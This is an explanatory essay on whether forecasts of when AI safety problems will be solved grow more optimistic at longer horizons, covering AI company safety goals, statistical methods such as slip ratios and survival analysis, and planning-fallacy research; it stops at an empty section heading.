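# Are forecasts of when AI safety problems will be solved more optimistic at longer horizons?

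## What counts as a forecast that an AI safety problem will be solved?

AI safety is research and engineering meant to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or through behavior their makers did not intend. Much of this work is unfinished, and the companies that build the most capable systems and the researchers who study them often name a date by which they hope or expect to complete some part of it. Past statements can help show whether these dates tend to be too early, and whether the error is larger for dates further ahead.

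Forecasts differ in how far ahead they look and in what they promise. In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a goal of solving the core technical problems of controlling AI systems much smarter than people within four years. On 19 October 2026, Anthropic added a goal to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), a public list of dated safety goals. It planned to publish a proposal within 57 days, by 15 December, on how governments can support independent evaluators who work inside AI companies. Any comparison of the two has to allow for the difference between solving a scientific problem and publishing a document, as well as the difference in horizon.

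### Alignment, interpretability and safeguards

Alignment is the work of making an AI system do what people intend. The standard method in 2023 was to have people rate a model's answers and train the model towards the answers they preferred. OpenAI worried that people would be unable to judge the work of a system far more capable than themselves.

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a model. A model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers set by training, not on rules written by programmers, and nobody can simply read off from those numbers why the model gave one answer and not another. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares the field's aim to an MRI scan that would reveal a model's faults.

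Safeguards against misuse are meant to stop people from using a model to do harm, for example to build a biological weapon. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026) dates the company's plans for these safeguards to October 2024. The plans have four layers: limits on who gets access, programs that screen requests and answers in real time, slower checks afterwards, and a procedure for blocking "jailbreaks", which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules.

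### Milestones and horizons

A safety milestone is a stated result that would make AI systems safer and is specific enough that someone could later judge whether the speaker reached it. A pledge to take safety seriously does not qualify. Many statements fall somewhere in between. For example, OpenAI wrote in a footnote that solving its problem would include convincing the machine learning and safety community that it had done so. This is only a partial test, because it leaves open how many sceptics must be convinced. Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team, told Daniel Filan (2023), in *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike*, that researchers disagreed a good deal about how hard the problem was, and that experts might reasonably disagree about whether a given system was aligned.

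The horizon of a forecast is the time between the day someone makes it and the date it names. A month's delay is a larger error on a two-month forecast than on a four-year one. The slip ratio accounts for this by dividing the time a milestone took by the time forecast. If the forecast date is imprecise, the horizon is uncertain. In April 2025, Amodei said Anthropic's goal was to reliably detect most model problems through interpretability "by 2027". The horizon is about 20 months if he meant the start of that year and about 32 if he meant the end.

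Milestones also differ in what they require. An output milestone requires the speaker to produce something, such as a report, a policy or a tool. In February 2026, Anthropic committed to writing an internal report by 1 April on how changes to its data retention rules could improve its safeguards. It finished the report on 29 March, according to *Previous goals* (2026), its archive of goals it has completed or changed.

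An outcome milestone requires the speaker to solve a problem. On the same day in February, Anthropic set itself the goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of the hundreds of outsiders it pays to find them through its bug bounty. Writing reports on jailbreaks would not have met this goal. By its own assessment, Anthropic met it on 6 October 2026. It had been "highly confident" about the data report but only moderately confident about the jailbreak method, explaining that progress on a research problem can be hard to predict.

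Some goals contain both, such as the February goal concerning Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how the model should behave. By 1 October 2026, the company was to have a process for checking its training data against the document, and to be systematically assessing Claude's behaviour and publishing the findings. The intended result, that serious violations in real use become rare, was listed as a "long-term goal" with no date. A company that dates its outputs but not its outcomes can meet its deadlines consistently without showing that it can predict when a hard problem will be solved.

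### Predictions, goals, commitments and conditional promises

A forecast is what someone expects to happen, while a goal is what they will try to bring about. The same person can have both for nearly the same thing. Amodei wrote that he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years. A few paragraphs later, he gave his company's goal for 2027. The two milestones are worded differently and may not describe quite the same achievement, but a reader who mistook the goal for a forecast would think Amodei expected success in under three years rather than 5 to 10.

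A speaker who makes a commitment accepts an obligation. Alongside the four-year goal, OpenAI's 2023 announcement committed 20% of the computing power the company had already secured to the problem. OpenAI cautioned that it was "not guaranteed to succeed" at the goal, but attached no such caution to the computing power, which it controlled. The team never received anything close to that share, according to the people who spoke to Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. Companies sometimes specify which kind of statement they are making. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), its framework for managing catastrophic risks, describes the roadmap entries as public goals on which the company will openly grade itself, rather than hard commitments.

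A conditional promise depends on what AI systems can do and has no set date. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, explained it in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). In his example, if a model could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon of mass destruction, its developer must reliably prevent even a determined user from getting that help and secure the model against theft. Until the developer can do both, it should hold the model back.

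Such a promise has no horizon, so it cannot run late in the ordinary sense. It becomes a schedule once someone forecasts when the capability will arrive. Karnofsky imagined a developer that expects the dangerous capability in a certain number of years and therefore plans to have jailbreak-proof restrictions by then, though he also warned that nobody could guarantee a solution to jailbreaks within any particular time. Anthropic's roadmap contains a real example. The company considers it plausible that its systems could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, and it expects to have accomplished most of its safety goals by then. This plan combines a forecast about capability with one about safety work, and it fails if either the capability arrives early or the safety work runs late.

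### What a missed date shows

A missed goal is weaker evidence of a mistaken belief than a missed prediction, because teams sometimes set goals they don't expect to meet. A team might give itself a one-in-three chance of finishing by a certain date and adopt the date anyway, because a tight deadline makes people work faster. If it sets nine goals like this, it should expect to miss six. Counting those misses as errors would make the team look far too optimistic, although its beliefs were exactly right. The same six misses would be evidence of overoptimism if the team had said each time that it would probably finish by the date. The more ambitious the goal, the weaker the evidence from missing it.

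Leike, for example, gave Filan three reasons for OpenAI's four-year goal. The team wanted a goal that was really ambitious, it wanted one that felt achievable, and it needed the answer soon enough to be useful if AI advanced quickly. Only the second reason concerns how long the work would take. Leike added that the project might take longer if sufficiently capable models were slow to arrive, but the problem would then be less urgent too. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written after he had joined Anthropic, Karnofsky (2026) offers a comparison from running, where he chooses a target for its effect on his speed. He finishes a 5K faster when he is trying for a personal record than when he is trying for a world record.

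Goals still reflect some belief about what is achievable. Karnofsky reports that when Anthropic drew up its roadmap, the staff involved asked who would need to take part in each item and whether those people thought it doable. The company also writes that it hopes and expects to meet the targets on time or early. If it missed most of them, that would count against its judgement almost as heavily as a set of failed predictions. OpenAI called its own goal "incredibly ambitious", so missing it would be weaker evidence of poor judgement. Goals reached early also need careful interpretation, since a company that intends to grade itself in public has a reason to pick dates it can beat.

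A broken commitment is a separate case. If a company withholds computing power it promised, outsiders learn something about its priorities but very little about how hard the research is.

### Why the dates matter

Developers decide how fast to build partly on when they expect protections to be ready. Karnofsky describes how such an expectation affected Anthropic's policy. The company's earlier policy implied that it would pause if its models crossed certain capability thresholds before strong enough protections existed. At the highest thresholds, this meant security against state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable probability of crossing them within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have such security by then without a pause that might last years or restrictions with much the same effect. He also argued that a pause by one company would not make its rivals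 stop. In February 2026, partly because of the expected delay in security, Anthropic gave up the implied promise. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the institute GovAI thought it better on balance to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company would not follow in practice, but it feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Governments face a similar calculation. Amodei argued in 2025 that export controls on computer chips could give the United States a lead of one or two years over China, and that it might use part of the lead to let interpretability catch up before building the most powerful systems. That works if interpretability is a year or two short of what is needed, but the lead would help much less if it is eight years short. In the same essay he thought it too early for laws to require interpretability checks, because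 the methods were too undeveloped for anyone to tell what such a law should require. By June 2026 Amodei was calling for binding regulation modelled on aviation, with technical testing of the most capable models. Legislators who write a testing rule need some idea of what the tests will be able to detect when the rule takes effect. A foundation choosing between a project that is supposed to deliver in two years and one that is supposed to deliver in ten is also relying on somebody's dates, and if distant dates are the least reliable, the longest plans are based on the worst information.

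### Which statements to admit

A statement can serve as a case if the speaker made it in public on a known day, it names a milestone and a date for reaching it, and there is a source for what happened.

The last two conditions are harder to satisfy than they look. In 2023 the White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The text included phrases such as "empowering trust and safety teams" but no criteria for judging whether a company had done so. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) had to break the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators before they could check whether the companies had kept them. The 16 companies scored 53% on average. But the researchers counted only what companies had disclosed by the end of 2024, so a company that did the work without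 publishing sufficient evidence could still score zero. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), and some of them may have withheld evidence for security reasons. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify both the goal and the evidence that would show it had been met.

If nobody has reached a milestone yet, we include the forecast as long as a source describes the current state of the work, but we don't count it as a success or a miss until its date passes. We include conditional promises only if someone has put a date on them. The sources for outcomes also deserve different amounts of weight. In Anthropic's archive the company grades itself, and Kahn relied on half a dozen people who would not be named.

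These conditions over-represent companies that publish target dates, because a company that never names a date is left out and can't be recorded as late. Anthropic will supply a large share of the short-range cases, because it archives its old goals with the day it set them, the target date and often its confidence at the time. GovAI counts 11 other companies with similar safety frameworks and hopes they will adopt roadmaps too.

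## How could a record of forecasts show that optimism grows with the horizon?

Once a milestone has been reached, its forecast has three dates: the day *t* when the speaker made it, the date *d* the speaker named, and the day *a* when the result came. The horizon is *h* = *d* − *t*. The slip is *a* − *d*, which is negative when the result is early. For example, Anthropic finished its report on data retention three days early, so the slip was −3 days. The slip ratio is (*a* − *t*)/(*d* − *t*), which is 1 for a result that comes on time and 2 for one that takes twice as long as forecast.

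Slip and slip ratio can move in opposite directions as the horizon grows, so anyone who says that distant forecasts are "more optimistic" has to say which measure they mean.

### Three ways of being late

Three hypothetical organisations each forecast that projects will take 3, 12 and 48 months. The first always finishes six months late, perhaps because every project has to wait for the same review. The second always takes 1.5 times as long as it forecast. The third takes *h*^1.2 months to finish a project it forecast would take *h* months, so its one-year projects take nearly 20 months and its four-year projects take more than eight and a half years.

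| Pattern | Measure | 3 months ahead | 12 months ahead | 48 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed delay | Slip (months) | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| | Slip ratio | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.125 |
| Proportional delay | Slip (months) | 1.5 | 6 | 24 |
| | Slip ratio | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Growing proportion | Slip (months) | 0.7 | 7.7 | 56 |
| | Slip ratio | 1.25 | 1.64 | 2.17 |

The organisation with the fixed delay is no more optimistic about distant dates than near ones by either measure. Its ratio falls because six months is a small part of a four-year plan. With a proportional delay, the slip grows sixteenfold between the shortest and longest horizons, which is the weak form of horizon-dependent optimism, but a planner could correct every forecast by multiplying its duration by 1.5. Only the third organisation shows the strong form, in which the multiplier needed to correct a forecast increases with the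 horizon. The planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own tasks will take, could produce any of the three patterns.

At 12 months the patterns are almost impossible to tell apart, with slips of 6, 6 and 7.7 months. A large collection of one-year goals could therefore show whether an organisation runs late, but not whether the lateness depends on the horizon.

### Fitting a line

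Real projects scatter around any pattern, so a researcher would fit a line to many forecasts:

log(*a* − *t*) = α + β log *h*

Subtracting log *h* from both sides gives the logarithm of the slip ratio, which equals α + (β − 1) log *h*. If β is above 1, the ratio rises with the horizon, which is the strong form. At β = 1.2, as in the third organisation, each doubling of the horizon raises the ratio by about 15%. If β is 1, the ratio is the same at every horizon, and α sets its size. If β is below 1, the ratio falls as the horizon grows, as it does for the organisation with the fixed delay, where the fitted β is about 0.65.

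The weak form can hold even when β is below 1. If work takes 2 × *h*^0.9 months, for example, the slip grows from 2.4 months at the shortest of the three horizons to 17 months at the longest, even though the ratio falls from 1.8 to 1.4.

Logarithms keep a few very long delays from outweighing many slightly early finishes in the average. A project can take ten times as long as forecast, but the ratio of actual to forecast time can't fall below zero. On a logarithmic scale, taking twice as long as forecast and taking half as long are errors of the same size.

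*The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts* (Mincer and Zarnowitz, 1969) describes a similar test, which economists call the Mincer-Zarnowitz test. Economists regress outcomes on forecasts and check whether the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1.

The test needs a fair number of completed forecasts. Suppose that the times taken typically differ from the fitted line by a factor of two in either direction, and that the forecasts are spread evenly over the three horizons in the table. With 20 completed forecasts, the 95% interval around a β estimate of 1.2 would run from about 0.9 to 1.5. That would rule out the fixed six-month delay, which has a β of 0.65, but not a proportional delay, which has a β of 1. It would take about 75 completed forecasts to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 1.2 from 1.

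### Forecasts stated as probabilities

Some forecasters give a probability that a milestone will arrive by a certain date. One outcome can't show that a 70% forecast was wrong, but about 70 of every hundred such forecasts should come true. A researcher can group the forecasts by horizon, such as under one year and one to three years, and compare the stated probabilities in each group with the share of events that happened. If optimism about safety milestones grows with the horizon, the stated probabilities would exceed that share by more in the longer-horizon groups.

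In 2021 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, compared forecasts with outcomes at different horizons, using 47,548 forecasts from PredictionBook, a website where hobbyists record predictions on many subjects. Events happened less often than the forecasters expected, and the shortfall was larger beyond a year. The analysis included a rough correction for each range of horizons, fitted to half of the more experienced forecasters' data. It turns a stated 70% into 64% for horizons under one year, 53% for one to three years, 54% for three to five and 49% for longer ones. Rethink Priorities advised treating these numbers with caution, because the corrected long-range forecasts still did not match outcomes well in the other half of the data. Only 1,369 of the forecasts were for events more than five years away. And since many of the events were neither good nor bad, expecting too many of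 them isn't quite the same as optimism.

A researcher who looked only at accuracy would have missed the pattern. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0), for which lower is better. On PredictionBook it improved from 0.162 for forecasts under one year to 0.140 for those over five years. The long-range questions attracted more low probabilities, and forecasters who call an event unlikely score well when it doesn't happen. Rethink Priorities suspected a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group reverses in the pooled data. Forecasts of a given event may get worse with distance even if the events people choose to forecast far ahead are easier to predict.

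Probability forecasts have a practical advantage, because a forecast of what will happen by 2027 can be scored at the end of 2027 whether or not the milestone has arrived. But the researcher must wait until that date to score any forecast, even one that has already succeeded. If someone forecast in 2024 that a result would arrive by 2030, a success can be recorded as soon as it happens, while a failure cannot be recorded until the end of 2030. Counting early successes will therefore make long-range forecasters look too cautious.

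### Forecasts that are still open

Suppose a company allowed 48 months for a result and 60 months later nobody has achieved it. The slip ratio is unknown, but it must be more than 1.25. Medical researchers have the same problem in most trials, because some patients are still alive when the study ends. Statisticians call these cases right-censored, and *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) introduces the methods for dealing with them.

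*DeepSurv* (2018), a paper on predicting patients' survival, points out that people who use ordinary regression typically discard unfinished cases, which can bias the result. With forecasts, discarding them makes long-range forecasters look less optimistic than they were. Suppose that at every horizon a third of milestones take 0.8 times as long as forecast, a third take 1.5 times as long and a third take 2.5 times as long, so optimism doesn't vary with the horizon. Five years after the forecasts, all of the 3-month and 12-month goals are complete, with a median ratio of 1.5. Only the fastest third of the 48-month goals are complete, after about 38 months, because the others need six years and ten years. An analyst who kept only the completed goals would find a ratio of 0.8 at 48 months and conclude that the long-range forecasters had been pessimistic. Entering today's date as the finishing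 date for the open goals would also bias the result, because it understates how long they will take.

Survival analysis counts an open forecast as unmet for as long as it has been observed, without assuming that it is about to succeed. The simplest method is the Kaplan–Meier estimate. Each time a goal is met, the analyst multiplies the estimated share of unmet goals by the fraction of those still under observation that were not met at that point. In an example with five forecasts of similar horizons, three came true at slip ratios of 1.0, 1.5 and 1.8, and two are still open at ratios of 1.2 and 2.0. At 1.0, one of the five succeeds, which leaves 80% unmet. The forecast open at 1.2 then drops out of the count, so at 1.5 one of the remaining three succeeds and the unmet share falls to 53%. At 1.8, one of the remaining two succeeds and the share falls to 27%. The median ratio is the point where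 the share drops below half, which is 1.8 here. It would have been 1.5 if the open forecasts had been left out.

Researchers use this outside medicine too. *Too much information*, a study of computer programs that solve logic problems, uses it for the problems still unsolved when the researchers stopped the programs.

A regression can also include open forecasts. *Survival Analysis Part II* (Bradburn, Clark and colleagues, 2003) describes the accelerated failure time model, log(*T*) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x* + ε, where *T* is the time until the event and ε is random variation. Substituting *a* − *t* for *T* and log *h* for *x* gives the equation for β. Fitting the model uses the probability of the observed time for each completed forecast, and the probability that the work would last at least this long for each open one. The analyst usually has to assume a particular shape for the distribution of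 times, and this assumption matters most where few goals are complete, which for AI safety means the longest horizons.

### Withdrawn and rescheduled goals

Open forecasts can safely be left out once they stop being observed only if the reason they stop is unrelated to how the work was going. Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2004), in *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis*, state that the Kaplan–Meier method assumes whatever ends the observation is independent of when the event would have happened. As an example of where this fails, Clark and colleagues describe patients who leave a trial because they are getting worse. Similarly, if a company drops a goal because it is going badly, treating that goal as merely unfinished makes the forecasts look better than they were.

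Withdrawal can also make success impossible. *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data* (2024) distinguishes censoring, after which the event may still happen unobserved, from a competing event, after which it cannot happen. For example, a patient who has died cannot later develop cancer. If a company says it will publish a report and then cancels it, the cancellation is a competing event. But if the company says that a technical problem will be solved by some date, the wait for a solution continues after it closes its project, because somebody else may solve the problem.

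Withdrawals affect distant goals most. If organisations withdraw 2% of their unmet goals each month, about 6% are gone within three months and 62% within four years. The four-year goals that remain until they are met will tend to be those met quickly. A careful analyst would therefore do the calculation twice, first treating withdrawn goals as open and then as never met, and trust a conclusion about β only if it holds both times.

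Rescheduling is harder to notice. Suppose a company sets a 12-month goal, in month 11 postpones it to month 18, and then meets the new date. The slip ratio is 1.5 when counted from the original announcement. If the analyst keeps only the latest dates, this late 12-month forecast is recorded as a seven-month forecast that was met on time, so the original date has to stay in the record.

### Noise, and sorting by the wrong quantity

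It is nearly true by definition that the projects that took longest overran the most, so this pattern is not evidence that optimism grows with the horizon. If a team forecasts 12 months for each of four projects and they take 6, 12, 18 and 36 months, the slip ratio rises from 0.5 to 3 with the time taken, although the horizon was the same every time.

Research on cost overruns has had the same problem. In *How Does Project Size Affect Cost Estimation Error?*, Jørgensen, Halkjelsvik and Kitchenham (2012) found that studies reported larger percentage overruns on larger projects when they measured size by actual cost, but smaller overruns or no difference when they measured it by estimated cost. They attributed part of the disagreement to the imperfect correlation between estimates and outcomes. A test of whether optimism grows with the horizon therefore has to sort forecasts by how much time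 the speaker allowed, as the regression does.

Sorting by horizon introduces a smaller bias in the opposite direction. *Interpretation problems related to the use of regression models* (Jørgensen and Kitchenham, 2012) examines whether larger software projects are more efficient. Jørgensen and Kitchenham simulated 3,000 projects in which effort was exactly proportional to size, so the true slope was 1, then added random errors of about 10% to both quantities. Regressing effort on size gave a slope of 0.80, which made larger projects look more efficient. Regressing size on effort and inverting the slope gave 1.25, which made them look less efficient.

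Horizons are imprecise too. Amodei's goal for interpretability "by 2027" could mean 20 months or 32, and someone who names 2030 might just as easily have named 2031. This matters more when the horizons span a narrow range. With a true β of 1.2 and errors of about 20% in the horizon, a record with horizons of 3, 12 and 48 months would give an estimate of about 1.16. A record with horizons only between 20 and 32 months would give about 0.4, which would hide the effect.

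Whether to correct for this depends on the question. A funder who wants to turn a stated date into a realistic one can use the uncorrected line, as long as future dates are as vague as past ones. Jørgensen and Kitchenham note that a model can be useful for estimation even if its slope does not show the underlying relationship. A psychologist who wants to know whether people's judgement gets worse with distance needs the corrected slope, which requires knowing how large the noise is.

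### Which forecasts enter the record, and who grades them

People are more likely to remember a grand prediction that failed than a modest one that came true. If a compiler takes short-range goals from a complete archive and long-range ones from newspaper articles about failed predictions, β will be too high. Other kinds of selection lower it. In their simulation, Jørgensen and Kitchenham removed the quarter of projects that had needed the least effort, and the slope fell from 0.79 to 0.55. The same could happen if a record of forecasts omitted goals achieved quickly, perhaps because nobody thought them worth reporting. Only the slow short-range goals would remain, so short-range forecasters would look more optimistic than they are.

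A forecast can also be in the record because it has not come true, since people keep discussing unsolved problems. A similar problem in medical studies is left truncation, in which patients are observed only after they have already survived for some time. *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data* warns that ignoring left truncation makes survival look longer than it is. With forecasts, the same mistake would exaggerate the delays. The remedy for all of these problems is to collect forecasts from lists written before the outcomes were known, and to follow every item on them.

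Vague success criteria make it unclear when a goal was met. A one-year goal to make a model "robust to jailbreaks" might count as met after 14 months on a lenient reading but still be unmet after 40 on a strict one. The slip ratio would be about 1.2 on the first reading and more than 3.3 on the second. Mincer and Zarnowitz began their work on economic forecasts by asking for verifiable predictions, and much of the public record on AI safety would not meet that standard. When the wording is loose but usable, an analyst can choose a reading before looking at the outcome, or report the result under both readings.

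Companies that grade themselves have a reason to grade leniently. It is hard to pretend to have published a report, but there is more room for judgement in deciding whether a company can detect most of a model's flaws. If lenient grading is most common for hard research goals, and those goals tend to have the longest horizons, it will hide some of the optimism at long horizons. A team can also meet its date by quietly doing less, for example by publishing a shorter report, and measuring delays will not reveal that either.

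### Near and distant goals differ in kind

Companies tend to give near dates to output milestones, such as policies and reports, and distant dates to outcome milestones, such as solving a research problem. Suppose outputs always take 1.1 times as long as forecast and outcomes twice as long, whatever the horizon. If nine in ten near goals are outputs and nine in ten distant goals are outcomes, the average slip ratio will be about 1.2 for the near goals and 1.9 for the distant ones. The record would then look like the strong form of horizon-dependent optimism, even though the ratio rises only because research problems are harder to schedule than documents.

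Researchers can calculate the size of this bias when they can measure the missing factor. In a set of software projects that Jørgensen and Kitchenham examined, the slope of effort on size was 0.94, but it fell to 0.71 when they added the projects' duration to the regression. Larger projects also lasted longer, so the first slope had included part of the effect of duration. With forecasts, researchers could similarly estimate β from outcome milestones alone or add a term for the kind of milestone. These methods fail if every distant milestone is an outcome and every near one an output, because the effects of horizon and kind can't be separated without some overlap.

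Confidence can also vary with the horizon. Anthropic was more confident in the near date for its data report than in the later date for its jailbreak method. If that is typical, the company should miss distant deadlines more often even when its beliefs are accurate at every horizon.

### Following one milestone or one forecaster

The cleanest comparison uses repeated forecasts of a single result. Suppose a researcher predicts that a problem will take 30 months to solve. After 30 months it is unsolved, and she predicts another 18. In month 48 she predicts another 9, and the problem is solved in month 60. The actual times from each forecast were 60, 30 and 12 months, so the slip ratios (actual time divided by predicted time) are 2.0, 1.67 and 1.33. The ratio is higher at longer horizons, and differences between kinds of result, such as a report and a scientific breakthrough, cannot explain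 this, because the problem and the test for success stayed the same.

Forecasts from someone who always says a solution is 20 months away can't show that optimism grows with the horizon. If the solution arrives in month 60, the ratios of actual to predicted waiting time for forecasts made in months 0, 20 and 40 are 3, 2 and 1, but the horizon is 20 months each time. The forecaster was too optimistic at first, but we can't tell from these forecasts whether they would have been more optimistic at a longer horizon.

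Repeated forecasts also have a weakness, because the forecaster learns more over time. By month 48 the researcher had watched four years of work on the problem, so her later forecasts may have been better for that reason and not because the date was close. Asking one person on one day to date several milestones, some near and some distant, avoids this, because the person's knowledge and temperament are the same for every answer. The distant milestones may still be harder, so all the milestones should at least be of the same kind.

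With either method, ten forecasts of the same event provide less evidence than ten independent ones, because if the event takes unexpectedly long, they will all be too optimistic. Rethink Priorities makes a similar point about long-range forecasts of different events, many of which share the same sources of error. It expects that the pandemic upset many predictions made in 2015 on a range of subjects. A sudden change in the pace of AI progress could likewise upset forecasts for a whole list of safety goals, so a convincing test needs many milestones and forecasts made in more than one period.

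## Do people in other fields grow more optimistic the further ahead they look?

Psychologists and economists have compared forecasts with outcomes for decades, and they mostly agree that people are too optimistic on average. They agree less about whether this optimism grows with the forecast horizon, and the answer differs between fields.

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the planning fallacy, in which people expect their own project to go to plan even when they know that most similar projects ran late. They had small projects in mind as well as large ones such as railways and opera houses. The fallacy is easiest to study in everyday work, where a researcher can collect many predictions and wait for the results.

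### Students predicting their own work

In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross telephoned 37 psychology students who were finishing an honours thesis and asked when they would hand it in. Fewer than a third met their best estimate, and fewer than half met the date they gave assuming everything went as badly as it possibly could.

Two other studies covered shorter tasks, such as writing an essay or fixing a bicycle. The table shows averages for the tasks students finished, and slip ratios calculated from those averages.

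| Task | Number finished | Predicted days | Actual days | Slip (days) | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honours thesis | 33 | 33.9 | 55.5 | 21.6 | 1.64 |
| Academic task planned for the next week | 91 | 5.8 | 10.7 | 4.9 | 1.84 |
| Other task planned for the next week | 62 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 4.2 | 1.84 |
| School project planned for the next two weeks | 70 | 6.0 | 7.1 | 1.1 | 1.18 |

The thesis had the longest horizon and the largest delay, but not the largest delay relative to the predicted time. This fits delays that grow in proportion to the horizon better than delays that grow faster than the horizon, so it supports only the weak form of horizon-dependent optimism.

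The comparison is rough, partly because the averages leave out unfinished work. Four thesis students had not finished two semesters later. If each took eight months and had predicted about the same as the others, the thesis ratio would be about 2.2. But 16 of the 78 non-academic tasks were also unfinished when the researchers last checked, so a full correction would raise the non-academic ratio as well. The horizons also range only from five days to five weeks.

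Deadlines also matter. In the one-week study, students whose academic task had an external deadline had 12.9 days on average to finish it. They predicted they would take 5.9 days and took 11.0. Their finishing times correlated strongly with the deadlines (0.82), but their predictions correlated only weakly (0.23). In the two-week study, students had to state the deadline before making a prediction, which may be why their predictions were more accurate. The thesis had no external deadline, and this could explain some of its long delay.

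Students in the one-week study were on average 74% confident in their predictions that they would finish the academic task on time, but 37% did. It made no difference whether the researchers had told the students that they would check. Later researchers have found that people also underestimate how long many kinds of personal, academic and paid work will take, according to *Backward planning*, a paper on whether people predict better when they plan a task from end to beginning.

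### Moving the same task further away

Writing a thesis and repairing a bicycle differ in more than their horizon, so some psychologists have kept the task the same and varied only how far in the future it lies. Many of them started from Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman's construal level theory, according to which people think about distant events in terms of their general purpose and about near events in terms of concrete details. For example, people think of making a list as writing things down if they will do it tomorrow, and as getting organised if they will do it next year.

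Distance should make people more optimistic if the details it leads them to overlook include difficulties. *Looking at the World from a Distance*, Kanten's doctoral thesis on time predictions, describes an experiment in which people read that a city would offer a week of free parking, either next week or in a year. Those who read that it would happen in a year found it easier to think of arguments for it and harder to think of arguments against it.

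Distance does not always make people more optimistic. In one experiment in *Predicting the Near and Distant Future* (Nussbaum, Liberman and Trope, 2006), people predicted how well they would do on a quiz, which they would take either in the same session or a month later. Some expected multiple-choice questions and others expected harder, open-ended ones. People who were about to take the quiz were more confident if it was multiple choice, but the format did not affect the confidence of people who would take it in a month. Distance therefore raised confidence only for the harder quiz, because people with a month to wait overlooked the details that made it harder.

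But in Kanten's own experiments, students were less optimistic about tasks further ahead. Those who imagined doing a task in a year's time estimated that it would take up to 60% more work than those who imagined doing it soon. In another study, students estimated that they would need more hours to type out fifty pages of an old handwritten diary if they did it in the distant future. Kanten's explanation is that an hour seems short to someone thinking about a whole year, so the same work seems to need more hours. In support of this, students whom Kanten had first led to think abstractly drew a shorter line to represent an hour than students led to think concretely. The result is not obvious, since second-year psychology students asked to guess it predicted the opposite.

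Other researchers have found that distance can make time estimates more optimistic. In an experiment by David Armor and Aaron Sackett, which Kanten discusses, people expected to complete half of a scavenger hunt faster when the hunt was hypothetical than when they thought they would actually take part. Kanten suggests that the hunt was more engaging than the typing, and that distance may trigger opposing processes whose relative strength depends on the task.

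Kanten did not measure how long the tasks took, so the students who gave larger estimates may have been more accurate or may have overestimated. Estimates of working hours also leave out late starts and interruptions, which can delay a finishing date by months. By comparison, someone who plans to type the diary next year and underestimates the job by ten hours will finish only slightly later than planned. Kanten cites work by Buehler and colleagues in which people's predicted finishing dates were too early but their estimates of working time were about right on average. Kanten's experiments show that distance in time can make people more cautious about the size of a job, but they don't favour any of the three patterns of delay.

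### Long tasks and short ones

A forecast can also have a long horizon because the task itself is long. Experiments can test whether people underestimate long tasks more. The researcher sets the size of each task, which avoids the problem of sorting tasks by their actual or estimated size. *Time Predictions* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2018) describes several such experiments. In one, people predicted how long they would need to count the sheets in a stack of paper, and they were more optimistic about larger stacks.

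In another experiment, people watched a circle for between about half a second and 0.85 seconds, then held down a key for what they thought was the same time. They held it too briefly for the longest intervals and too long for the shortest. A week later they repeated the exercise with intervals from 0.85 to 1.2 seconds. The 0.85-second interval, which they had underestimated before, was now the shortest, and they overestimated it. People seem to pull their judgements towards the middle of whatever range they are used to.

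Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen conclude from these experiments that people tend to underestimate longer tasks more and may overestimate short ones, at least among small tasks. They add that nobody knows how far this applies to large projects.

Even if it does apply to them, distant forecasts need not be too optimistic. Suppose a manager has two projects, one that will take 10 months and one that will take 14, and cannot tell which is which. The best forecast is 12 months for both. The manager overestimates the short project and underestimates the long one, but projects with a 12-month forecast take 12 months on average. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen similarly say that pulling estimates towards the middle can make them more accurate. Optimism grows with the horizon only if people pull their estimates further towards the middle than their uncertainty justifies. For example, if a task that takes twice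 as long always gets a forecast only 1.8 times as long, the slope β from the previous section would be about 1.18, which is the strong form.

The way a researcher asks the question can reverse the pattern. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen asked IT professionals how much of a project they could complete in a given time. Those who had 20 working hours expected to complete about 20% of it, and those who had 100 hours expected to complete 50%, which is only 2.5 times as much work in five times the time. If they worked at the same speed in both cases, the ratio of actual to forecast time would be twice as high for the shorter period, which corresponds to a β of about 0.57. Students likewise expected to read four pages in five minutes but only ten in half an hour. Plans that fix a date first and then list what to finish by then may therefore be most overloaded when the date is close.

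The unit people estimate in can also lead them to allow more time for long projects. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen asked 74 software professionals to estimate two tasks in either hours or workdays. For the smaller task, estimates in workdays came to 88 hours, compared with 45 for estimates in hours. For the larger task, the figures were 335 and 224 hours. People usually plan long projects in weeks or months, so the larger units alone may make their estimates more generous.

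### Government budgets and company earnings

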